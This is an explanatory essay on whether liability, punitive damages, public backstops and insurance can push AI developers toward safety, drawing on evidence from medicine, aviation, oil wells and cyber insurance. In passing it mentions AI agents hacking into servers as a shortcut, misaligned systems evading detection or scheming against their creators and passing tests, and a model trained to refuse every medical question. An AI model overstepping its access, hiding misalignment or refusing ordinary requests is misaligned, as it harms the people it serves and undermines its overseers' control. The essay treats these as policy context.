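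Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts will find many smaller harms that correlate with uninsurable risks. Filan raised a similar worry about highly capable systems, which might either behave well or do something terrible without getting caught. Weil replied that some misaligned systems will have narrow or short-term goals and no reason to avoid getting caught once they have achieved them, while others will try something ambitious and fail. He added that his scheme doesn't need many lawsuits, or even one, if developers expect a near miss to be likely. He sees no strong reason to expect near misses to be rare, but in *The limits of liability* he accepts that punitive damages would not reduce an uninsurable risk that was unlikely to produce near misses.

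### What a court would have to know

A jury that applied the formula to the clinical trial would have to estimate the chance that the same system would cause a catastrophe, and how much of the harm would be more than anyone could pay for. It would have to make both estimates as a reasonable person would have at the time of release, given what the developer knew or should have known. It would also need to estimate the chance of the smaller incident, because an incident that was bound to happen calls for a much smaller award than one that had a 5% chance.

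The elasticity is probably the hardest of these to estimate. After a break-in, the developer could retrain its agents not to use hacking as a shortcut, or block the one route they used. Either would prevent the same break-in, but retraining might greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, while blocking the route might not reduce it at all. The court would have to predict which one a developer facing large damages would choose, and estimate its effect on the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

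Weil suggests estimating N by testing the model. Evaluators would list the ways the model could cause a catastrophe and, for each one, estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that it would do it if it could. The sum of the expected harms would be a lower bound on N, because the list would miss some possibilities. Estimating what a model would do if it could is more or less the problem of measuring alignment, so the scheme still requires solving that problem, though only after the first accident.

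Weil counts the delay as an advantage because the failure is itself evidence. But in his article on the formula, he says evaluators may use the accident to decide which dangers to investigate and shouldn't raise their estimates because of it, since the developer didn't know the accident would happen when it released the model. On the podcast he was less strict and wanted juries to learn something from the failure, but not too much.

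The award depends heavily on these estimates. If a jury thought the chance of catastrophe was 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the $18 billion award would fall to $1.8 billion. If it thought the chance was 1%, the award would rise to $180 billion, more than the developer's $100 billion. Weil doesn't think juries need to be precise, as long as their errors aren't biased. Yet even unbiased errors matter when the developer can't pay the largest awards. If nine juries in ten awarded nothing and the tenth awarded $180 billion, the average award would be the correct $18 billion, but the developer would pay only $10 billion on average.

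The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler rule for juries, a fixed formula that sets punitive damages by how many warning signs on a checklist an incident matched. Weil finds that formula arbitrary and thinks juries would still need considerable discretion to apply it, for instance to a system that was only partly self-improving. He would welcome a better approximation of his own formula, with inputs that are easier to estimate, but doesn't think anyone has one yet.

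Trout expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely. He also thinks that punitive damages for a correlated risk would send developers a very indirect and noisy signal, and that developers might see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety work. This is plausible, because if $100 million of legal work cut an expected $900 million in punitive damages by a third, it would save $300 million, as much as the precaution in the example costs, without making the model any safer.

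### What American law allows

Weil's version of punitive damages would require major changes to American law, starting with removing the requirement of malice or recklessness. Under current law, a developer could impose a large uninsurable risk through ordinary negligence, or without negligence at all, and owe no punitive damages. Economists have long argued that this requirement makes little sense if the purpose is deterrence. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes liability. Weil told AXRP that courts hadn't followed their advice and probably wouldn't follow his. Many lawyers see punitive damages partly as a way for society to express disapproval, which is hard to reconcile with imposing them on a company that did nothing especially wrong.

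Another obstacle is that the Constitution limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. If the break-in at Hugging Face cost $2 million (the figure invented earlier), an $18 billion award would be 9,000 times the loss. For an award that size to be only nine times the loss, the victims would have to lose $2 billion.

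Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), for example, the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, and several justices considered the harm the defendant's scheme could have done. But in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that the potential harm in such cases was harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe would be people other than the plaintiff, so *Williams* seems to be a more serious problem for Weil than the size of the multiple.

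The legislation that Weil prefers could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness. It would warn developers in advance, which might satisfy some of the Supreme Court's due process concerns, though it's less clear that this would answer the objection in *Williams*. Weil has also considered sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, so that a few plaintiffs would not collect billions of dollars for a disaster that didn't happen.

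### The state as insurer of last resort

Governments have usually covered uninsurable risks themselves. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an American nuclear accident, the nuclear industry covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which the government could demand security measures, transparency or premiums in return for its promise to pay.

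Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI because it relieves the company of the worst risks. He leaves open whether it was a good arrangement for nuclear power, where regulators at least know how to make the plants safe. Nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so he wants developers to bear the risk of catastrophe, directly or through private insurance.

Trout (2024) would also make developers pay, but before any harm occurs. For catastrophes that insurers can still cover, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes strict liability up to a cap, with compulsory insurance. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would lead developers to reduce their activity rather than take more care. Whether it would depends on what precautions are available. With a $200 billion cap, halving the risk in the running example saves the developer $100 million,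 so it would still decline the $300 million precaution.

For the remaining risk, Trout would have the government cover developers' liability. Every company that trained a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run, based on its risk. In the example, the fee would be $900 million. The precaution that halves the chance of catastrophe would cut the fee by $450 million, which, added to the original $50 million, would save the developer enough to make the precaution worth taking. The developer would gain nothing by suppressing small incidents unless the people who set the fee mistakenly took fewer incidents as a sign of a safer model.

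Most of the people setting the fee would be experts answering a survey. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks respondents for their own estimate and a prediction of what others will say, then pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. People who hold a view usually think it is more common than other people do, so honest reporting offers the best chance of a bonus if most other respondents are honest too. Developers would also take part because of what they know, even though they would want to understate their own risk. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, and fining developers that collude.

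The method gives experts a reason to be honest, but honest experts can still be wrong. If a misaligned model had fooled all of them, they would give similar answers and still earn their bonuses. Trout considers the theory sound but wants more tests of how well the method works in practice.

Trout's proposal may also repeat a mistake he criticizes in Price-Anderson. The nuclear program set its indemnity fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more carefully. Trout recommends a fee that depends on computing power, and his sample survey question asks how likely a disaster is from an AI trained with a given amount of it. If the fee depended on nothing else, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for equally large training runs, and the $300 million precaution would again save only $50 million.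 Trout mentions individual fees, but to set them the experts would need to judge how safe each developer's model was.

Trout would spend the fees partly on safety research, which developers have too little reason to fund on their own. The government would add to developers' contributions under a formula that favors projects with many contributors. In the standard version, a project would receive $16 million in total if four developers gave $1 million each, but only $4 million if a single developer gave $4 million.

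Charging for risk in advance is close to the tax on AI risk that Weil rejected. He told AXRP that a government able to measure a model's risk perfectly at release could simply decide whether to allow the release. Trout would presumably reply that juries need much the same estimate, and that a survey of experts is a better way to get it than a trial. The survey does have the advantage that it can be done before a near miss happens.

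Public cover could also make developers more careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that a badly designed government backstop creates severe moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will pay. Trout responds that the government already insures developers for free, because it can't credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help or to let a critical industry collapse. A fee would at least make developers pay for that protection. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks why the public should underwrite the risks of a private technology that, unlike vaccination or renewable energy, does not clearly produce public goods.

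Trout admits in a footnote that governments are also judgment-proof when the risk is existential. No government could compensate the victims of human extinction, so for harm on that scale the program would only be a tax.

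## What has liability done for safety in other industries?

The theory makes two predictions that economists can check outside AI. People should take more care when they expect to pay for more of the harm they cause, and less when bankruptcy would spare them from paying. These predictions are hard to test because accidents also fall for other reasons, such as better equipment or stricter inspectors. The best studies use a law or court ruling that suddenly changed who pays for harm while the safety rules stayed much the same.

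### Doctors

American medicine should show whether frequent lawsuits are enough to make people careful. According to *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error*, up to 75% of doctors in low-risk specialties and 99% in high-risk ones will have faced at least one malpractice claim by age 65.

Yet most of the 37 studies that Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed for the medical journal *JAMA* in 2020 found no association between malpractice liability and the quality of care. Many of the studies look at what happens to patients when a state caps malpractice damages. That is a fairly weak test, because a cap may barely change an individual doctor's incentives. Insurance usually pays the damages, and a doctor's premium often depends little on his or her own record.

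In a 2016 paper, Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena studied states whose courts stopped judging doctors by the customs of other local doctors and adopted a national standard. Where the switch demanded more of doctors, the quality of hospital treatment seemed to improve. Frakes and Jena found no matching decline where the switch demanded less, or where states capped damages. The states didn't switch at random, so other changes in medicine may explain part of the improvement. But if the result is right, liability spread good practices that doctors elsewhere had already adopted. A court could similarly push a lagging AI developer to catch up with its rivals, but only if at least one of them already had a better method.

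Medical lawsuits are also poor at identifying careless doctors. According to *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law*, injuries are common but claims are rare, and only a small fraction of injuries lead to payment. Many invalid claims result in payment, and the amount may depend more on the severity of the injury than on the quality of care. Shavell's model predicts a weak incentive to take care when so few injuries lead to payment.

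Doctors who change how they practice after a lawsuit may not become safer. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error* cites a survey of 282 physicians with recent claims, in which 36% said they ordered more tests, 22% avoided certain patients and 20% avoided certain procedures. Some of the extra tests may have helped, and doctors who hadn't been sued recently might answer differently. An AI developer could similarly train its model to refuse every medical question, which would reduce lawsuits without making the model any better aligned.

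### Small aircraft

In 1994, Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended manufacturers' liability for most small aircraft once they were 18 years old. The law immediately covered about two-thirds of the private fleet. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that accidents fell by about 11%, although one might expect them to rise if liability makes products safer.

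Helland and Tabarrok drew a sample of 20,000 aircraft from American registration records for 1982 to 2003 and matched them to accident reports. They compared aircraft over and under the age limit before and after the law, allowing for model, year of manufacture and the gradual effect of age. An aircraft's annual chance of an accident fell by about 0.08 percentage points, from a base of 0.74%. The decline was almost the same when they included only aircraft that turned 18 after the law passed. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987 and found no effect. A later version of the paper put the decline at 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

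This is probably because owners and pilots became more careful once they could no longer sue the manufacturer. They flew less at night, and there is some evidence that they also wore seat belts more often, filed more flight plans and had their aircraft inspected more regularly. Manufacturers could do almost nothing about planes they had sold 18 years earlier, so the study isolates the owners' response. For the same reason, it can't show whether liability had made manufacturers design safer planes.

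Helland and Tabarrok estimated that the law prevented about 58 deaths a year, which assumes that fatal accidents fell along with the rest. But when they separated accidents by severity, only minor ones had clearly declined. Minor accidents were 12% of the total, so they would have had to disappear almost completely to produce the whole 11% decline. They say that a fall of that size looks too large, and they don't put much weight on it. The evidence that pilots changed their behavior is therefore stronger than the evidence that the law saved lives.

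Their model shows why it matters who pays when two parties can both prevent an accident. Suppose a crash does $1 million of harm, of which the manufacturer pays 60% and the owner bears 40% (all figures here are invented). The owner could spend $5,000 on a precaution that cuts the chance of a crash by one percentage point, which would save the two of them $10,000 on average. But the owner's share of that saving is only $4,000, so the owner skips the precaution. The manufacturer would likewise skip an equally effective $7,000 design change, because it would save only $6,000. Any split of the damages weakens both incentives, unless a court can observe the owner's carelessness and reduce the payment.

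The 1994 law happened to avoid this problem for older planes. Manufacturers had designed many of them expecting to pay for crashes, and owners then flew them knowing that the manufacturers wouldn't. Helland and Tabarrok think this may have led both to take the right amount of care. Lawmakers couldn't easily repeat this for AI, because developers keep updating their models and customers start using them right away. If a company expected the developer to pay for everything an AI agent broke, it would have less reason to limit the agent's access to its servers.

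### When liability keeps safer products off the market

Liability can also affect safety by changing which products people buy. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that liability expenses in the small aircraft industry rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They think this cut sales of new planes by 90% and kept pilots flying old ones, and that the aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

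The link between old planes and accidents seems easier to establish than the link between liability and sales, because other things, such as America's severe recession in the early 1980s, could also have put people off buying planes. If Nelson and Drews are even partly right, though, liability could have a similar effect in AI. Customers who found a large developer's new model too expensive might keep using an older, less reliable one, or download a free model from someone who could never pay damages.

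Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found another side effect in medical implants. After a manufacturer of jaw implants went bankrupt around 1990, injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials. DuPont and other suppliers became reluctant to sell to implant makers, and patents for implants fell compared with those for other medical devices. Patent counts don't measure safety, and some of the implants that were never developed might have been dangerous. But the case shows that a bankrupt company's liability can pass to its suppliers, which may leave the market instead of improving the product. An AI developer might stop selling to hospitals if it expected to pay for the mistakes of small medical software companies.

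This counts against Weil's hope that liability would lead developers to invent better safety methods. But the suppliers Galasso and Luo studied earned little from implants and could easily leave that market, whereas a frontier developer gets most of its revenue from its models. The developer is therefore more likely to stay and look for a fix, though it might still give up the uses that expose it to the most lawsuits, however valuable they are to the public.

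### Making Texas drillers able to pay

An oil company that has finished with a well must plug it, because an unplugged well may leak into groundwater. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, and a small company can avoid the bill by going out of business. In 2001, Texas passed a law that made drillers buy bonds, which are promises by a bank or insurer to pay some of the cost if the driller doesn't. The law added no new rules about how to drill safely, so its effects are a good test of whether judgment-proof companies, which can't pay for all the harm they cause, take too little care.

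Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small companies' environmental record improved substantially after the state required them to have a bond. Each company had to get one when it next renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months and companies couldn't change them, so Boomhower could compare companies that already had a bond with similar ones that didn't yet.

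Boomhower's *Online Appendix* shows that the share of the smallest companies leaving the industry rose from 16.5% to 28.3% in the year the bonds were introduced, while the share of the largest companies leaving hardly changed. Companies that left after the change abandoned 65% fewer wells for each lease they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%, and blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrolled, fell by 69%.

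The environmental results depend mostly on comparing Texas before and after the law, so they are less certain than the results on which companies left. Boomhower checked the eight other rules that Texas regulators introduced or amended around the same time and found them mainly procedural. Using neighboring Louisiana as a comparison reduced the estimated fall in blowouts to 51%, which is still a large effect for a law about who pays. However, he could measure blowouts only statewide, not by company.

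Part of the improvement among drillers came from careful companies replacing careless ones. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) explains that insurers set premiums according to a driller's finances and safety record. The small drillers with the worst records left the market, and production moved to larger companies that followed the rules. Violations by large drillers hardly changed. Insurers could set premiums this way because they could look up a driller's violations. There is no comparable public record of how well an AI developer aligns its models.

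The bonds probably did more to screen out weak companies than to pay for cleaning up after them. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* compares the $565 million in bonds that Texas holds with the $37.9 billion that plugging and cleaning up its wells could cost. The bonds would cover less than 2% of that, though many operators will presumably pay for their own wells. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports that the state has a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, which are unplugged wells whose operators have gone out of business.

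Companies can also sell a well before they have to pay to plug it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed wells in Texas and three other states and found that the lowest-earning wells were especially likely to be sold, and to go to companies that earned less. Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar unsold wells, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Some of these sales have an innocent explanation, since a small company with low costs can run a poor well profitably for longer. Sellers may also get rid of wells that are unusually expensive to plug. But when a large company sells a worn-out well to a company with no money, it also passes on the cost of cleanup.

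An AI developer could do much the same by licensing a risky model to a small company that sells it under another name. If a rule required insurance only from the model's current operator, it would then need to cover the small company too, or keep the developer liable after the sale.

### Letting parent companies off the hook

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a change in the opposite direction. Superfund, the American cleanup law, makes companies pay to clean up sites they pollute. When the polluter was a bankrupt subsidiary, some federal appeals courts made its parent company pay if the parent had controlled it or could have. Other courts did so only in unusual cases such as fraud. In 1998, the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* made it harder nationwide to hold parent companies liable, but it changed little in regions that already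 had the narrower rule.

Akey and Appel compared factories in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003, using data on 6,953 parent companies. Many parents had factories in both groups, so Akey and Appel could compare factories with the same owner in the same year. After the ruling, factories in the affected regions put about 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than factories in the other regions. Factories without a parent company showed no increase, so a local economic boom or a change in public attitudes is an unlikely explanation.

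The factories made about 15% to 17% fewer changes to equipment and production processes that would have reduced pollution, and they didn't produce more goods. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, as Shavell's theory predicts, since a parent benefits from the ruling only if its subsidiary can't pay. The main weakness is the pollution data, which the factories reported themselves. Nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution, so the estimated percentage increases in pollution are sensitive to how one treats the zeros.

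These results suggest that an AI developer would also take less care if it could move its most dangerous experiments into a thinly funded subsidiary. Akey and Appel also found that subsidiaries' credit scores worsened after the ruling, so some parent companies may have responded by leaving them with less money.

### How AI compares

Four features help explain why liability seems to have worked better for some of these harms than for others. The table's entries for AI are judgments, and current AI harms vary widely.

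| Type of harm | How often does it happen? | How soon does it show? | Can a court trace the cause? | Can the defendant pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical injury | Often | Usually within days or months | Often difficult, because patients were already ill | Usually, through insurance |
| Small aircraft accident | Over 1,000 a year in America | Immediately | Usually, after an official investigation | Usually |
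| Abandoned well | Often | Years after drilling | Usually, to the last operator | Often not, without a bond |
| Factory waste | Continuously | Often years or decades later | Difficult when several companies used a site | Often not, if only a subsidiary is liable |
| Present-day AI harm | Often, but mostly small | From hours to never | Easier for a break-in than for a scam | Yes, if it is a large developer |
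| AI catastrophe | Never so far | Possibly only once it is too late | Uncertain, and courts might not survive | No |

When harm is frequent, insurers and courts can learn from it, and researchers can find out whether liability is working. The American aircraft that Helland and Tabarrok studied had 1,778 accidents in 1993 alone, so the researchers could detect a decline of 11%. If AI developers had an average of 80 serious incidents a year, and the incidents were independent of one another, the yearly count would vary by about nine, or 11%, through chance alone. Researchers couldn't tell from one year's figures whether a new liability rule had made a difference of that size.

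An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers is fairly similar to a plane crash in how quickly the harm appears and how easily it can be traced. The victim notices, experts investigate, and the records often indicate who was responsible. AI advice that makes thousands of people's medical decisions slightly worse is closer to the injuries that rarely lead to malpractice claims. Liability is likely to do more to prevent the break-ins, so a developer with a fixed safety budget may neglect the bad advice even if it does more harm in total.

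Hidden misalignment resembles buried waste because the danger can build up for years before anyone gets hurt. Akey and Appel could study buried waste because American law requires factories to report how many pounds of each chemical they release, and officials can check the reports. When a misaligned model passes its tests, there is no comparable quantity for developers to report or officials to check.

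The largest AI developers can pay for the harms their models cause today, but a startup or the anonymous publisher of a free model may not be able to. No developer could pay for a catastrophe, which puts them all in the position of a small Texas driller without a bond. The Texas and *Bestfoods* studies are good evidence that companies take less care when they can't pay for the harm they might cause. The Texas remedy of requiring a bond isn't available for harm on the scale of a catastrophe.

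It also matters whether the victims are customers. A pilot can refuse to buy a plane with a bad reputation, but someone who lives near a leaking well never chose the driller. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout argues that market pressure already helps to prevent small harms and harms to customers, so insurers can add less in those cases. The feared AI catastrophes would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the developer, so liability or regulation would have to provide more of the pressure for safety.

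### The rules that were already there

None of these industries relied on liability alone. American pilots must have a flight review every two years, and their planes need regular inspections. Helland and Tabarrok warn that aviation is heavily regulated and gives consumers a lot of safety information, so removing the right to sue might not make people more careful in other industries. In Texas, drillers already had a duty to plug their wells and protect groundwater, and officials counted violations of those rules. The bonds gave small companies a financial reason to obey them.

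The pollution study is more favorable to liability. A separate federal law regulated factory waste from production to disposal throughout the period, yet pollution rose when parent companies became harder to sue. The technical rules evidently didn't fully determine how much factories polluted, and liability affected the amount. This fits Shavell's case for using liability and technical rules together.

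In Texas and in the factories, companies knew how to reduce the harm, for example by plugging a well or replacing a leaking pipe, and decided whether to spend the money. AI developers also have some working methods, such as stronger sandboxes and closer monitoring, and these studies suggest that a solvent developer would use more of them if it expected to pay for break-ins. The studies offer much less support for expecting liability to make a developer discover how to align a model, because none of them tested whether liability leads companies to invent new safety methods.

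## Can insurers supply the safety standards that the law leaves out?

Texas insurers charged careless drillers more because the insurers had money at stake and could consult a public record of violations. Some scholars hope that insurers will treat AI developers the same way and end up writing the detailed safety rules that legislatures haven't written. They call this "regulation by insurance."

### How an insurer could regulate a developer

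An insurer would first assess what a developer's models can do, who uses them and how the developer tests them. It would refuse to cover the most dangerous developers. For the others, it would set a premium to match the risk and make the cover conditional on certain precautions, such as keeping AI agents off the open internet during tests. The insurer's inspectors would check that each developer kept to these terms during the policy, and the insurer could reject a claim from a developer that had broken them.

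The insurer has a reason to do all this because it pays the claims. But insurance also gives the developer less reason to be careful, and the insurer has to offset this moral hazard before it can make anyone safer.

Only some of these steps require a measure of safety. An inspector can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet without knowing how dangerous the model inside is. But the insurer needs a measure of safety to assess the developer, and it uses that assessment to set the premium and decide whether to refuse cover. It also needs to know which precautions reduce claims, or it will require the wrong ones.

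In the earlier example, the model had a 5% chance of causing a $1 billion accident, and $20 million of alignment work would cut the chance to 1%. If the insurer can tell whether the developer did the work, a fair premium (ignoring the insurer's own costs) is $10 million with the work and $50 million without it. If the insurer can't tell, and half of all developers do the work, it has to charge everyone $30 million.

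| Type of policy | Developer's cost if it skips the work | Developer's cost if it does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Full cover, premium matches the risk | $50 million | $30 million |
| Full cover, same premium for everyone | $30 million | $50 million |
| Cover above the first $500 million, same premium for everyone | $40 million | $40 million |

With a uniform premium and full cover, the developer saves $20 million by skipping the work. A uniform premium can also cause adverse selection. Careful developers may decide that $30 million is too much to pay to cover $10 million of expected harm. If they drop their cover, only careless developers remain and the premium rises to $50 million.

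In the last row, the developer pays the first $500 million of any loss itself, which is just enough for it to break even on the work. The insurer doesn't have to measure anything, but it also adds nothing to the incentive, which comes from ordinary liability for the half of the risk that the developer hasn't insured.

### Fire codes and car crashes

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for insurers as regulators in a 2012 article, *Outsourcing Regulation*. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, they compared insurers to regulators, because both set standards and monitor behavior, and to courts, because both verify harms and decide who caused them.

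Supporters have some good historical examples. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and American states and cities still adopt its model codes as law, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that car insurers funded crash ratings and lobbied for airbags, and that deaths per mile driven fell by 90% over the 20th century, though better roads and hospitals presumably explain much of that drop. He also points to workplace injuries, which fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after American law had clearly made employers liable and insurers had sent safety engineers into factories.

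Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied to this literature in 2022 with *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*. They accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but critics like them have collected cases in which insurers underpriced risk to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information.

Both sides could be right about their own examples. Fires and car crashes happen often enough for an insurer to learn what causes them, and an inspector can see whether a wall is made of brick. It is much harder for insurers to regulate a risk that changes every year, inside systems they can't easily examine. Computer security is such a risk, and insurers have covered it for more than 20 years.

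### What cyber insurers could and couldn't check

In 2002, California passed a law that made companies tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Many of those people sued, and companies bought insurance to pay for the lawsuits. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market for this insurance, hoping that insurers would spread good security much as fire insurers had spread sprinklers.

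This didn't happen, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). Insurers sent applicants long questionnaires about whether they encrypted their data, used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and had a plan for responding to an attack. A company could truthfully answer yes to all of these and still be easy to break into, because it had set up the encryption badly or forgotten to protect some old accounts. Most insurers couldn't verify the answers in any depth, so they set premiums mainly by a company's revenue and industry. The company then paid the same whether or not it improved its security, as in the second row of the table.

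*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that cyber insurers risked losing business if they examined clients' security more closely. Brokers and clients pressed for light, unintrusive assessments, so many insurers kept using questionnaires. Insurers also learned little from their own claims. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because a plaintiff might obtain the record. A wave of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

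*Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (Schneier, 2017) quotes a study of insurers' pricing formulas, which found that many used a simple flat rate but the more sophisticated ones took account of a company's security controls. But Schneier's *On Cybersecurity Insurance* approvingly quotes another paper that called cyber insurance "a weak form of governance" with discounts too small to matter much.

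Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurance helped companies pay the costs of cyberattacks but did little to prevent them. They argue mostly from how insurers behaved. Comparing breaches at similar companies with and without insurance would be stronger evidence, but companies don't report most attacks, a problem insurers also faced.

Multi-factor authentication is the main counterexample. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making it standard practice. Trout agrees that insurers eventually required it, along with software that watches computers for signs of an attack. He adds that they have begun to scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. This is evidence of better monitoring, but it doesn't establish that break-ins fell.

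Schwarcz and Wolff also say that many insurers require multi-factor authentication, so the dispute is about how much it helped. It was unusually easy to require because it already existed, almost any company could use it, and an insurer could check at least roughly whether it was switched on. Some AI precautions are similarly easy to require. After the attack on Hugging Face, an insurer could have told every developer to isolate its test environments better and record everything its agents did. It couldn't have told them how to train an agent that wouldn't try to break out, because there is no established method.

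Trout also argues that premiums can discourage risky activity even if insurers don't measure safety, because even a crude premium rises with the size of a company or the scale of its deployments. If the uniform premium is $30 million per release, a developer will cancel a release that would earn only $25 million. This partly answers Shavell's worry that companies release too much under a negligence rule. But a uniform premium discourages careful developers as much as careless ones.

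### Trout's conditions and the nuclear precedent

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* tries to replace arguments from examples with a general test. The first question is whether companies take too little care, for instance because they couldn't pay for the harm they might cause or because they are racing one another. If companies already take enough care, insurance has little to correct. The second question is whether insurers would correct the problem. According to the paper, that depends on the type of policyholder, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market is organized.

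Frontier AI does well on the first step. The developers are competing for an enormous market, and their founders tend to be optimists. A single disaster could also ruin the reputation of all of them, so each would like the others to pay for prevention. Trout therefore finds significant potential for insurers to reduce harm. He doesn't expect them to do so by default, because they would rather exclude catastrophic risks than study them. (Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but he says that he finished the research before he joined.)

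His preferred solution is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The few leading developers would insure one another against catastrophes and leave routine accidents to the ordinary insurance market. The law would hold developers liable without proof of fault, so that the mutual's staff would spend their time on the technology instead of legal defenses.

A mutual could also pay for research that no single developer would fund. In the earlier example, a $100 million alignment method would save five developers $40 million each. A mutual that insured all five would save $200 million in claims, so it would pay for the research. Its members would also have a reason to watch one another, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. But they would have to let competitors' inspectors see their most secret work, and they might all prefer a lenient standard to an expensive one.

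Catastrophes are the hardest thing to insure. A car insurer doesn't need to know much about any one driver, because the accidents of thousands of drivers average out. An insurer covering a few AI developers against catastrophes has no such average to rely on. Trout argues that it can control its losses only by modeling the dangers in advance, monitoring the developers and insisting on strong safeguards.

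Trout relies heavily on the example of nuclear power. American nuclear plants buy insurance from a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and from a pool of insurers called American Nuclear Insurers. The insurers inspect plants, rate their safety and model possible accidents. In the 1970s, with very little data, they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. A government report estimated once in every 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, those estimates imply one incident every four years and one every 200 years. Trout says only the insurers' estimate turned out to be within the right order of magnitude. Serious incidents have since fallen by more than 90%.

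The estimate is impressive, and it suggests that insurers can price some risks without a long record of losses. The fall in incidents is harder to credit to insurers, because a federal agency licensed and monitored the same plants. Nuclear power is therefore better evidence that insurers can supplement technical requirements than that they can replace them.

CSIS also doubts that the nuclear model fits AI. An accident at a nuclear plant damages one area, but a fault in a popular AI model could harm thousands of unrelated businesses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Trout's plan partly answers CSIS's doubt because it covers a handful of developers, who are about as easy to find and inspect as nuclear operators. But if the damage exceeded the members' assets,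 a mutual would be no more able to pay for it than they were.

Trout thinks AI is in one respect easier to insure than early nuclear power, because an insurer can cheaply stress-test a working model by trying to make it misbehave, which nobody would do to a working reactor. This helps with many ordinary failures, but much less with hidden misalignment, which tests can miss. Trout expects less trouble from adversaries in AI than in computer security, "at least where AI systems aren't scheming against their creators," which is a large exception for an insurer of catastrophic risk.

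### What insurers refuse to cover

Many insurers were preparing to stop covering AI while scholars discussed how insurers might regulate it. Until recently, most business policies neither mentioned nor excluded AI, so they probably paid for some of the harm it caused. Insurers call this silent cover. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (2026) cites an estimate by Aon that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way.

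In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard wording many American insurers use, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a business's general liability policy if they arise out of generative AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion, for any "actual or alleged" use of AI. CSIS points out that a defendant could then lose its cover just because the plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint.

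More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to use exclusions like these. Regulators had approved over 80% of the requests by April, according to a report by The Information, a technology news site, cited by CSIS. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* names Florida, Connecticut and Maryland as the states that approved the most.

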